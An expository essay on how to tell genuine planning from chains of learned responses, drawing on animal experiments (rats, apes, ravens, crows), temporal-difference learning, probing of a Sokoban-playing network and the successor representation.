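# How planning and means-end chaining arise in learned agents

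## What separates a plan from a learned chain of actions

Planning means forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. Psychologists study it in people and animals, and engineers have written it into programs since the early decades of artificial intelligence. It is harder to identify in agents that nobody built to plan, such as a rat in a maze or a neural network that learns only from reward or from predicting text. These agents can reach distant goals through long sequences of actions, and researchers have disagreed for more than a century about which of those sequences are plans and which are chains of learned responses that happen to reach the goal.

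In one small task, pulling a string drops a key that opens a box of food. An animal or a robot pulls the string, picks up the key and unlocks the box. An observer sees three actions in a sensible order but cannot tell from the order alone why the agent took any of them.

The three actions may form an associative chain, a sequence in which each situation triggers the next action because reward previously strengthened that action in that situation. The string triggers pulling, the key on the floor triggers picking up, and the key in hand triggers unlocking. The agent doesn't have to represent the food while it pulls the string. The actions may instead form a means-end chain, in which the agent chooses each step because it expects that step to make the next one, or the goal, possible. This agent pulls the string to get the key, which it wants in order to open the box.

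If the food spoils and the agent learns this in another room, a means-end agent leaves the string alone on the first trial after it returns. An associative agent still pulls the string, picks up the key and opens the lock, though it may turn away from the food at the end. It stops only after trials that end in spoiled food have weakened the links. The two agents also differ after watching someone fit a new lock. The means-end agent ignores the string and goes to the drawer where it knows there is another key, while the associative agent fetches the old key and tries it in a lock it cannot open.

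(Neither result is proof on its own. A planner that missed the change of lock will pull the string too. And an agent with thousands of trials on many different locks may have learned a separate response to each, so that it does the right thing with no thought of consequences. The test bites only when the change is new to the agent and the agent knows about it.)

In the 1930s, psychologists argued over nearly the same case, with real rats that learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. Edwin Guthrie, in *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), attributed this behavior to how the rats were trained. The experimenter lets a hungry rat eat from the pan, then slowly draws the pan away. An untrained rat scrabbles after it and sometimes catches the string in its paw or mouth. The experimenter moves the pan farther each time, until the rat pulls it in from 50 centimetres. According to Guthrie,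 the experimenter entices the rat to pull in the presence of the string, and the rat later does so without the enticement.

In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, Edward Tolman wrote that watching the animals gave him the opposite impression, that they first pull the string because they have already "got" the expectation that it brings food. He admitted that this was "pretty awful anthropomorphism", and added that an expectation in his sense needs neither words nor consciousness. He also agreed with Guthrie that animals learn plenty of stupid things, and supposed that learning ranges from "dumb" conditioning to "wise" expectation. Neither man reported what a trained rat did once the food had lost its value, which might have helped distinguish their accounts.

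### Where the contrast comes from

In the *Leviathan* (1651) chapter *Of the Consequence or Train of Imaginations*, Thomas Hobbes divided trains of thought into those that wander and those that a desire regulates. In a regulated train, a man who wants something thinks of a means that he has seen produce something like it, then of a means to that means, until he reaches "some beginning within our own power". In the locked-box example, he would think backward from food to key to string. Hobbes thought animals could do this too, but he had seen the forward direction, imagining everything one might do with a thing, only in people. He also held that one thought follows another only if the senses once delivered them in that order, so even planning, in his account, depends on association. Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) relied on association and reward alone, arguing that two laws account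 for all learning. Under the law of effect, satisfaction just after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and that response, and discomfort weakens it. Under the law of exercise, repetition strengthens the connection. Thorndike denied that the idea of a result can by itself produce the act.

Clark Hull of Yale tried to explain foresight and purpose with the same materials. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), he proposed that each movement produces a bodily sensation, which becomes the cue for the next movement. The series can then run off inside an animal faster than events outside it, so the animal flees before the danger arrives. Purpose, for Hull, was a stimulus, such as hunger, that persists through the whole series and so becomes connected to every act in it. He thought simple chaining was inadequate because this persisting stimulus can make the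 animal skip to the end. In his worked example, the next act draws 2 units of strength from the preceding cue and 2 from the persisting stimulus, but the final act draws 5 from the persisting stimulus alone. Skipping steps suits a person who once multiplied 49 by 67 on paper and now just answers 3283. It would work poorly for opening a locked box, and Hull meant it for acts that serve only to cue other acts. Tolman found the whole approach too mechanical. In an autobiographical sketch that Ritchie (1964) reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman*, he complained that Thorndike's reward reaches the animal as if "from a squirt gun", with no relation to what the animal was after. He held that purpose shows in behaviour, which persists toward a goal and improves with experience, and he ran maze experiments on rats to support his view that learning is knowledge of what leads to what.

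### States, values and models

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, supplies exact terms for the dispute. A state is the situation at a given moment: string hanging, key on the floor, key in hand. An action is what the agent does there, and the policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which it picks an action in each state. Reward is a number that arrives after an action, say 1 when the box opens and 0 otherwise. Value is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state, with later reward counted for less. If the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the value is the expected size of

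r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ = 0.9 and the agent follows the usual sequence, holding the key has a value of 1, seeing it on the floor has a value of 0.9, and standing in front of the string has a value of 0.81. An agent can do very well by storing a value like these for each action in each state and always taking the action with the highest value, without working out what that action leads to.

A world model is information in an agent that predicts what state follows from each state and action, such as that pulling a string makes a key drop. Search is planning that compares or extends several candidate sequences of actions, forward from the present, backward from the goal, or both. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the agent seeks because it helps to reach a further goal, as getting the key does here. Model-free training means learning from reward without being given or explicitly taught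 a model of what actions do. The term describes only the training, so a network trained on nothing but reward might still have learned, somewhere in its weights, that pulling the string makes the key drop.

### A three-part test

Machine-learning researchers have usually reserved the word "planning" for agents with an explicit world model, a separate component that a planning procedure consults. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a learned world model and a hand-written search procedure that runs on it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had neither and had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward. The usual definition would have ruled out planning in this network, so they used one that doesn't require an explicit world model. Under their definition, an agent plans if it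 forms sequences of potential future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does.

This definition is close to how other fields use the word "planning". In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal state. Neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Bush and colleagues drop only the requirement for an explicit model; the agent must still predict consequences in some way. They also exclude "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy and then simply acts on that policy.

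Each condition excludes some cases. A robot that runs a memorised script of pull, pick up, unlock follows a sequence but never evaluates it. Another robot might correctly predict that the key will not fit and still reach for the string. It evaluates the sequence, but the evaluation does not guide its actions.

Evaluation is a hard condition to pin down, because a value is already a sort of prediction. The 0.81 that the robot has stored for its position in front of the string could be called an evaluation of its future, but that number stays the same when the food spoils, until new trials lower it. A planner's estimate depends on what it expects a particular sequence of actions to produce, so the estimate drops as soon as the planner learns that the food has spoiled. Without some requirement of this kind, almost anything could be described in terms of means and ends. Hull (1937), in *Mind,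 Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quoted the psychologist Albert Weiss's analogy of a raindrop that falls from leaf to leaf and eventually reaches the sea. Each fall could be called a means to that end, though the drop has no purpose.

An agent that reliably predicts the results of action sequences it has never tried has a world model in the sense above, wherever the information is stored. For that reason, the disagreement with a purist who may still find "somehow" too loose is smaller than it looks.

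### Looking inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, which the network calculates from the previous layer using weights that training adjusts. Depth matters for planning because each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones, so a network with few layers has few steps in which to work out where a pull on the string leads. A recurrent network relaxes this limit by feeding its activations back into itself, which lets it run the same layers again and carry information from one moment to the next. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before every move.

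In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. Training adjusts the network's weights to give more probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Neither training procedure includes an instruction to plan, but both might favour planning if it earns more reward or helps to predict text that planners wrote.

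Researchers can test whether a network holds a given piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads that information from the network's activations. A linear probe has one list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k. It multiplies each weight by the matching activation in g, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest total, wₖ · g. Suppose the robot sees on its way in whether the box is full or empty. A researcher could record its activations when it faces the string and train a probe to tell "full" trials from "empty" ones.

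A high probe score would show that the information can be extracted from the network's activations, but the network may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this disconnect between the probe and the original network as the method's main limitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only for generating hypotheses, because they can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Probes can also detect a correlated feature instead of the intended one. If whoever fills the box also leaves the light on, the robot's probe may be detecting the light. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes scored above 50% on activations that lacked the intended feature but contained a correlated one, and that the score rose with the correlation.

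Bush and colleagues partly guarded against the possibility that a probe solves the puzzle itself by training the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If a probe does much better on the network's activations than on the board, the network has computed some of the information the probe extracts. They also limited their main probes to 160 weights each, which restricts how much of the puzzle a probe can solve.

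An intervention goes further: the researcher changes the network's internal activity and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The probe's own weights offer a convenient way to do it. Adding wₖ to the activations,

g′ = g + wₖ,

pushes them toward answer k. So the researcher writes "empty" into the robot's activations while the box is in fact full. If the robot now leaves the string alone, information about the box was steering an action two steps before the box. If it pulls as usual, the robot may have been carrying the information without using it here, as an associative agent well might.

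The intervention may also have failed. Bush and colleagues found that too weak a push had little effect and that too strong a push lowered the success rate, probably because it drove the activations outside their normal range. They compared their results with those of similar-sized pushes in random directions, since any large enough disturbance will change behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures two other problems, changing the target property incompletely and disturbing other properties. Evidence on whether probes find what networks use is also mixed. Belinkov reviewed one study whose interventions suggested that they can, and another that removed properties from a language model's activations and concluded that they do not always.

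Even a clean intervention may not test the evaluation condition. If a researcher writes "key next" into the activations and the robot goes for the key, that establishes guidance, but an associative chain would respond the same way because its cues also cause actions. Evidence of evaluation requires the plan itself to change when the predicted outcome changes. If the researcher writes in "empty" as the predicted outcome, a probe for the robot's next few actions should stop finding the key among them before the robot moves.

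## How reward links actions into a chain

Under Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction strengthens the response that came just before it. This explains the last step at the locked box, where turning the key brings food, but not the first, where pulling the string brings only a key. An associative account of the whole sequence has to explain how food can strengthen an action two steps before the unlocking.

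Psychologists found an answer in conditioned reinforcement, the process by which a neutral event that precedes reward comes to reinforce actions that produce the event. A dog that has often heard a click just before food will learn to do things that produce only the click, and animal trainers rely on this. In the 1930s the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how the same process builds sequences of actions, which he called chaining. The chain grows backward from the food. Once holding the key has regularly led to food, holding it rewards picking it up, and the sight of the key on the floor then rewards pulling the string.

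### Value moves back one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, does the same thing in arithmetic. When an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way, it changes its stored value V for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes". The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the value, and γ is the discount on later reward. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the agent expected. The same error can train the policy, because a positive error means the step went better than expected.

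Suppose the robot at the locked box starts with every value at 0, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for leaving the third state, when it is holding the key. On the first trial, only the last step produces an error, so the value of holding the key rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the other two values stay at 0. On the second trial, picking up the key leads to a state worth 0.5, so the value of seeing the key on the floor rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The string doesn't gain value until the third trial, because on the second the robot updated it before the key on the floor had any value.

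| | String hanging | Key on floor | Key in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trial 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trial 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value moves backward one link per trial, so the first step of a ten-step chain would gain nothing until the tenth success. Some versions of the method spread a reward over several steps at once by keeping a fading record of recent states. On the third trial, pulling the string produces a positive error of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.2, before any food arrives. The sight of the key has reinforced the pull, which is an example of conditioned reinforcement.

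Hull had proposed a similar idea, the "goal gradient", in 1932. He held that reward strengthens the responses nearest the goal most and earlier ones progressively less, so a rat in a maze should stop taking wrong turns near the food before it stops taking them near the start. The table contains two such gradients. Discounting produces the permanent one in the bottom row. The rows above show a steeper, temporary gradient that flattens as value reaches the early states.

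The prediction error also resembles a signal in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys that release the chemical messenger dopamine. An unexpected drop of juice made these cells fire in a burst. After a light had regularly preceded the juice, the burst came at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dipped at the moment it was due. The robot's errors follow the same pattern. Once its values have settled, food from the box produces an error of 0, an empty box produces an error of −1, and the positive error comes when the string unexpectedly appears. A brain with such a signal could build chains without planning, though an animal that plans might have the signal too.

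### How far chaining can go

Researchers in animal behaviour have put the same idea to work on a larger claim. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, argued that chaining, with some help from inborn tendencies, may be enough to explain how most or all non-human animals come to behave efficiently. Their model keeps two stores. One holds v, the value of performing behaviour B in situation S, and the other holds w, the conditioned reinforcement value of S itself. When B leads from S to a new situation S′, both change:

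Δv(S→B) = αᵥ[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "change in", αᵥ and α_w are learning rates, and u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation. It is high for food, negative for injury, and slightly negative for anything neutral, since time and energy cost something. The animal then picks behaviour B with probability

Pr(S→B) = exp[βv(S→B)] / Σ exp[βv(S→B′)]

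where the sum runs over every behaviour B′ available to it. At β = 0 it picks at random, and a large β makes it nearly always pick the behaviour with the highest value.

The equation for w is the temporal-difference rule with γ set to 1 and a small penalty subtracted at each step in place of the discount. If food is worth 1 and each neutral step subtracts 0.1, the three states at the locked box settle at 0.8, 0.9 and 1, almost the same as before. The two rules differ more over long chains, where fixed penalties can add up to more than the reward, while discounting shrinks a distant reward but never makes it negative. They also differ in how actions are chosen. V assigns values only to states and a separate policy selects the action, whereas in the chaining model the v store determines the choice directly.

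Without w, the equation for v reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of associative learning from 1972. An animal using this rule can learn to unlock the box but never to pull the string. With w, the animal can approach the best possible behaviour. Engineers calculate the best course of action by dynamic programming, which requires a full description of the environment. It finds values such that each state's value equals the expected sum of the next state's reward and value. Chaining moves w toward the same condition a little with each experience and needs no description of the environment. Efficient behaviour over a long sequence is therefore poor evidence of planning.

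Chaining is slow, however, because the animal must complete the whole sequence by chance before any value can flow back. If one behaviour in ten is correct at each of four steps, and every mistake sends the animal back to the start, Enquist and colleagues calculate that learning takes at least 10,000 attempts. Learning is much faster if the animal sometimes starts close to the reward. Trainers arrange this by teaching the last step first, so that learning time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. It sometimes happens in nature too. Young black rats learning to strip pine cones for the seeds normally steal partly opened cones from their mothers. In one experiment, black rats failed to learn the skill even after three months unless the experimenters gave them such cones.

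The hardest case simulated is nut cracking by wild chimpanzees, who place a nut on one stone and hit it with another. This takes a sequence of five actions, and a repertoire of about 40 actions allows roughly 100 million such sequences. The simulated chimpanzee learned the right one in about 1,500 attempts, because most of its mistakes carried no penalty and it occasionally got an open nut, as infants do from their mothers. Its skill seemed to appear within about 100 attempts, which an observer could easily have called a flash of insight, but the underlying values had been rising all along.

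Mistakes are better evidence than successes for telling planning from chaining, because both can succeed in the same way. Enquist and colleagues simulated an experiment in which pigeons chose between pecking a red light and a green one. Pecking red turned on a yellow light, then a blue light, and then brought food. Pecking green turned on blue, then yellow, and brought nothing. The pigeons pecked green about 90% of the time, though a planner that remembered the order would have pecked red. Blue had gained value because it came just before food, and pecking green produced blue immediately. The model makes the same error as long as it can't tell a blue light that comes first from one that comes second.

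### Apes and ravens that save tools

Other researchers tested for planning by adding a long delay between choosing a tool and using it. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. Then they blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among several tools, a quarter of which would work. The ape went to a waiting room while the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the unblocked apparatus, but it got the food only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, the apes managed this about 30% of the time. With a 14-hour overnight delay, an orangutan named Dokana brought back the right tool seven times and a bonobo named Kuno eight times, in about a dozen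 trials each. A third experiment showed that the apes did not need to see the apparatus while choosing.

Mulcahy and Call ran a control to test whether the apes carried tools only because carrying them had been rewarded. An ape that brought the tool back found food waiting and did not need the tool to get it. Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that two of the four apes never brought the tool and the other two seldom did. If reward for carrying were enough to produce the behavior, the apes should have brought the tool more often.

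*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes a similar test on five ravens, which don't habitually use tools. The ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They also handled other objects that never brought a reward. Later, with neither the box nor the trading partner in sight, they chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, and had to wait before they could use what they took. Four birds took part in the tests with each object, though one later dropped out of the stone tests after she found a way to open the box without a stone.

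| Experiment | Wait before use | Result with stone | Result with bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | chose and used it in 78.6% of trials | chose it 143 times out of 144, exchanged 77.6% of those chosen |
| 2 | 17 hours | chose and used it in 88.8% | succeeded in 95.8% |
| 3, with a small piece of food also on the tray | 15 minutes | chose it in 73.8% | chose it in 73.2% |
| 4, with the same food on the tray | almost none | chose it in 100% | chose it in 100% |

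When the tray held food but no useful object, the ravens always took the food. Kabadayi and Osvath based their case for planning on two further results. First, the ravens chose the useful object in all eight first trials of experiment 1, before the test could have taught them to. Second, they chose it more often in experiment 4 than in experiment 3. This suggested to Kabadayi and Osvath that the object had no fixed value for the birds, and that the birds considered how soon they could use it.

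The first-trial result rules out learning during the test, but not learning during training. Before the test, each raven had exchanged the bottle cap for food 35 times and had got nothing for the other objects, so the cap already had a high conditioned value when the tray appeared. The psychologists Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf raised this objection in 2017. *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function* (Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020) summarises the criticisms that the ravens might have picked the most desirable object without thinking of the future, that repeated trials kept reinforcing that choice, and that the birds had no prior reason to expect a later chance to use what they took.

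Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested the objection by simulating both the ape and the raven studies with the chaining model. He simulated 500 animals and gave them roughly as many training and test trials as the real ones had. The large reward had a value of 6, the small one a value of 2, and all behaviours started equally strong. Training alone gave the stone and the bottle cap enough value to drive correct choices from the first test on, and the simulated ravens passed up the small reward because the useful objects had become worth more. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, as the real ravens had done against the real apes. Lind attributed this to the ravens' extra training and their experience with the useless objects. When he removed w, the simulated animals never learned to prefer the tool and took the small reward more and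 more often.

His model can also explain experiment 4 differently. With no wait, each correct choice led straight to food, whereas in the earlier experiments a raven had to pick up the object twice to get food, first when choosing it and again after the delay. More frequent reward raises the object's value, so the birds could have reached 100% without any sense of how far in the future the reward was.

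The simulation matches some of the results only loosely. It underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and showed too small a drop for the bottle cap in experiment 3. It did worst on Mulcahy and Call's control, where it predicted that the apes would bring the tool more often than they did. Lind suggests that the apes had trouble connecting the tool with food they got without using it. His simulated animals take objects and use them, but he assumes they already have the everyday skills of holding on to a tool for hours and carrying it between rooms, which were a large part of the apes' task. He concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out as the full explanation, and the simulations support that conclusion.

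### The replies and a harder test

*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to Redshaw and his co-authors, defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently sense, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. Lind pointed out that his model meets this definition. The model would fail the three-part test of Bush and colleagues, because it never forms or evaluates a sequence of future actions. So part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means, and ravens could pass one test and fail the other with exactly the same behaviour.

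An older experiment gives the defenders better evidence. As Osvath and Persson (2013) describe in *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees had learned over many rewarded trials to trade an object for food, but they failed to select and save the object when the trade was moved an hour into the future. If reward history alone made animals collect things for later, they should have succeeded. Their failure therefore counts against the simplest associative account, though one would hardly expect it from an ape that plans well either. Osvath and Persson later got two chimpanzees and two orangutans to select and save an object for a future trade.

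Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denied that the ravens had shown planning and called for experiments that explicitly test alternative explanations. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), including Taylor and Suddendorf, ran a preregistered experiment of this kind, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The crows first learned to use a stick on a tube, a stone on a platform and a hook on a dispenser. They then learned a routine with the tube, in which they saw it baited for a minute, chose one of five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube after ten more minutes. For the test, Boeckle and colleagues replaced the tube with the platform or the dispenser, in alternation. The five objects were always a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a bit of apple.

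The correct tool now changed from one trial to the next, and the stick had been rewarded most recently. A crow that took the object with the highest value would have kept taking the stick. Guessing would have given, on average, two correct choices in ten. Of the four crows that reached the test, one made nine correct choices, two made seven and one made three.

For three of the birds, this rules out the idea that each object has one stored value and the crow takes the object with the highest, but it doesn't rule out a subtler kind of chain. The crows already knew which tool went with which apparatus, so if they remembered the platform for five minutes, that memory could have cued them to choose the stone. The chaining model can be extended to work on remembered stimuli as well as present ones. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely but say they can't completely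 exclude it. They propose destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that plans should then take the apple, while a crow only following the cue should still take the stone.

Experiments with children show why equal reward histories matter. In an earlier experiment that Boeckle and colleagues describe, children under five remembered which problem they had seen but chose at chance between two tools that had both been valuable to them. Miller and colleagues gave 87 children aged three to five a version of the crow test in which two tools had earned equal rewards. The four- and five-year-olds did better than the three-year-olds.

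The crow result also drew a published critique, and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) answered it in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*. A later review, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024), still found "abundant disagreements" over how to interpret animal planning experiments. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) took up the question in elephants and described it as open.

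### Where chaining fails

A drop in reward spreads back along the chain as slowly as a gain does. Suppose the robot has finished learning, with values of 0.81 for the string, 0.9 for seeing the key on the floor and 1 for holding the key. The food then spoils, so opening the box earns 0. On the next trial, the value of holding the key falls to 0.5, but the other two don't change. On the second trial, the value of seeing the key on the floor falls to 0.675. The string's value stays at 0.81 until the third trial, when it falls to about 0.71. The rule changes a value only when the robot passes through that state. Outcome devaluation experiments exploit this delay by making a reward worthless away from the task.

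Chaining also can't join two pieces of experience that never occurred in sequence. Suppose the robot pulls strings in one room and sees keys drop, with no reward, and later learns in another room that a key on the floor leads to food. The key on the floor is now worth 0.9, but the string is still worth 0 because the robot hasn't pulled one since keys became valuable. If it pulls the string again, the string's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.4, but it has to make that pull by chance or for some other reason. A planner could combine the two facts without pulling the string again. Lind accepts this limit, noting that models like his can't simulate outcomes or reorganise what they have learned. This makes it harder for chaining to explain animals that combine separately learned skills on a first attempt than animals that save a tool they have used many times.

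## Tests that separate habit from purpose

Since the 1920s, psychologists have designed tests that exploit the weaknesses of chaining. They let an animal learn something about the goal or the route without repeating the whole sequence, and then record its first choices.

### Learning a maze without reward

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at Berkeley, reported running hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, one trial a day. One group found food at the end from the start. Two other groups found none until the third and seventh days respectively, and kept entering blind alleys until then. Their errors dropped steeply right after their first meal in the maze. Blodgett called this latent learning, because the rats had learned more on the unrewarded runs than their behaviour showed. Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in a maze with 14 choice points, where one group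 found food only from day 11. A textbook chart of their data, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, shows these rats doing as well on day 12 as rats that had found food every day.

Chaining has trouble explaining a jump like that. Under the one-step rule from the locked-box example, the first meal raises the value of only the last choice point, and the first of the 14 gains nothing until the fourteenth meal. With a fading record of recent states, one meal would raise the value of earlier choice points too, but it would also strengthen the wrong turns the rat made on that run.

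The unfed rats did get something out of each run, since the experimenter took them out of the maze at the end, and this may have been a mild reward. Kenneth Spence, an ally of Hull's, and Ronald Lippitt ran an experiment that deals with this. Their rats were neither hungry nor thirsty and ran equally often to both arms of a Y-shaped maze, one with food at the end and the other with water. After every run they went back to a cage with other rats. Spence and Lippitt then made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats mostly went to the food and the thirsty rats mostly to the water. Leaving the maze had been equally rewarding on both sides, so it can't explain the difference. (The effect had limits. In a later experiment by the same pair, rats that were thirsty during training showed no sign of having learned where the food was.)

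Tolman and Honzik also tested what rats do when a familiar route closes. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long path to food, and the short and medium paths shared their last stretch. The rats came to prefer the short path, then the medium one. When a barrier blocked the shared stretch, a rat following stored preferences would have backed out of the short path and tried the medium one. Most took the long path instead, as if they knew that the barrier blocked both shorter paths.

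A better-known experiment from 1946 is less convincing. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats for 12 trials on a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered a fan of new ones. The path the rats chose most often ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. But a lamp had shone along the last stretch of the training path, and the rats may have been heading for the lamp. When Ritchie started other rats from the opposite side of the room, they tended to choose paths toward the correct side but not toward the exact spot. Tolman called what the rats had learned a "cognitive map". According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, textbooks leave out the follow-up studies to the 1946 experiment, and some researchers now reject the idea that mammals form such maps.

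### Belief and desire

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a more direct test in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. Away from the lever, Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats an injection that made them ill, some after eating the pellets they had worked for and others after eating the free ones. Finally, all the rats returned to the lever, which now produced no pellets.

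In an outcome devaluation experiment, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. Experimenters then made one group sick after eating the food it had worked for, and the other after eating the free food. Both groups were equally sick, so illness alone couldn't explain a difference in pressing. The final test was without food, because a disgusting pellet after each press would discourage pressing by the law of effect. Rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. They must have had some knowledge of which food pressing produced, and used it before pressing had ever led to anything bad. They didn't stop altogether, however, and the remaining presses may have been habit. Later experiments found that long practice can remove the difference between the groups.

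Dickinson drew a general criterion from results like these and set it out with the psychologist Cecilia Heyes in 1990. An action is goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and on a desire for that outcome. Devaluation tests whether the action depends on the desire. To test whether it depends on the belief, an experimenter changes what the action causes, for example by delivering food just as often when the rat doesn't press. A rat that presses to get food should then press less, even though it likes the food as much as before.

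An action can look purposeful and still fail the belief condition. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they ran toward it, and followed them if they ran away. The chicks could have reached the food by running away from it, but they kept chasing it. They wanted the food, but their running didn't depend on knowing how it affected the bowl.

### The two-step task

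A devaluation test gives only one clean result per animal, because the animal starts learning about the change as soon as the test begins. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that separates the two strategies on every trial. A person chooses between two symbols, each of which can lead to either of two coloured screens, say pink or blue. On that screen the person makes a second choice, which may win money. The left symbol leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30%, and the right symbol does the reverse. These odds never change, but the chances of winning on each screen drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

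Suppose the left symbol leads to blue, which is unusual, and the person wins there. An agent that learns by simple reinforcement will tend to choose left again. A planner works out the value of each symbol from the screens it leads to:

V(left) = 0.7 V(pink) + 0.3 V(blue)

V(right) = 0.3 V(pink) + 0.7 V(blue)

If the win raises the value of blue by 0.4, left gains 0.12 and right gains 0.28. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to right, even though it has just won after choosing left.

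| Last trial | Simple reinforcement | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual screen, win | repeat | switch |
| Usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | switch | repeat |

(The entries give the direction in which each strategy pushes the next choice. Real people also tend to repeat themselves regardless.)

The 17 people whom Daw and colleagues tested, over 201 trials each, used both reinforcement and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so when it came on the screen that choice rarely led to. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on reinforcement and 39% on planning. They also scanned the participants' ventral striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine and whose activity follows prediction errors. Its activity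 reflected both kinds of prediction, although on the usual view this signal comes from a separate chaining system and should not have depended on the odds linking symbols to screens. The planning component of the signal also tended to be larger in people whose choices showed more planning.

### A stored prediction that passes for a plan

An agent can pass the devaluation test or the two-step task without planning. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a representation that splits value into two parts, which an agent can learn separately. One part is a list R of the reward expected in each state, and the other is a table M, the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines each entry M(i, j) as the time the agent can expect to spend in state j if it starts in state i and follows its usual policy,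 with later visits counted for less.

The formula comes from rearranging the definition of value, as *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several kinds of reward, shows. Let T hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Then

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves R as it is. For the robot at the locked box, let the third state be holding a key that fits the lock. With γ = 0.9, the table M is:

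| Starting from | String hanging | Key on floor | Working key in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| String hanging | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Key on floor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Working key in hand | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the third state brings reward, so R is 0, 0, 1. The string is therefore worth M(1,3) × 1 = 0.81, the same as under chaining. If the robot learns that the food has spoiled, it changes the last entry of R to 0, and the string's value becomes 0.81 × 0 = 0 without another pull. Under chaining, the value didn't begin to fall until the third trial.

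Now suppose the food is fine but someone changes the lock. Picking up the key no longer leads to having a working key, so M(1,3) should be 0, but it stays at 0.81 and the robot goes on pulling the string. The robot learns M by a form of the temporal-difference rule,

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

where 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. This changes a row of the table only when the robot passes through that row's state. With α = 0.5, the first trial after the change lowers M(2,3) from 0.9 to 0.45, and M(1,3) doesn't move until the second trial, when it drops to about 0.61. A planner that had watched the new lock go in would have left the string alone from the start.

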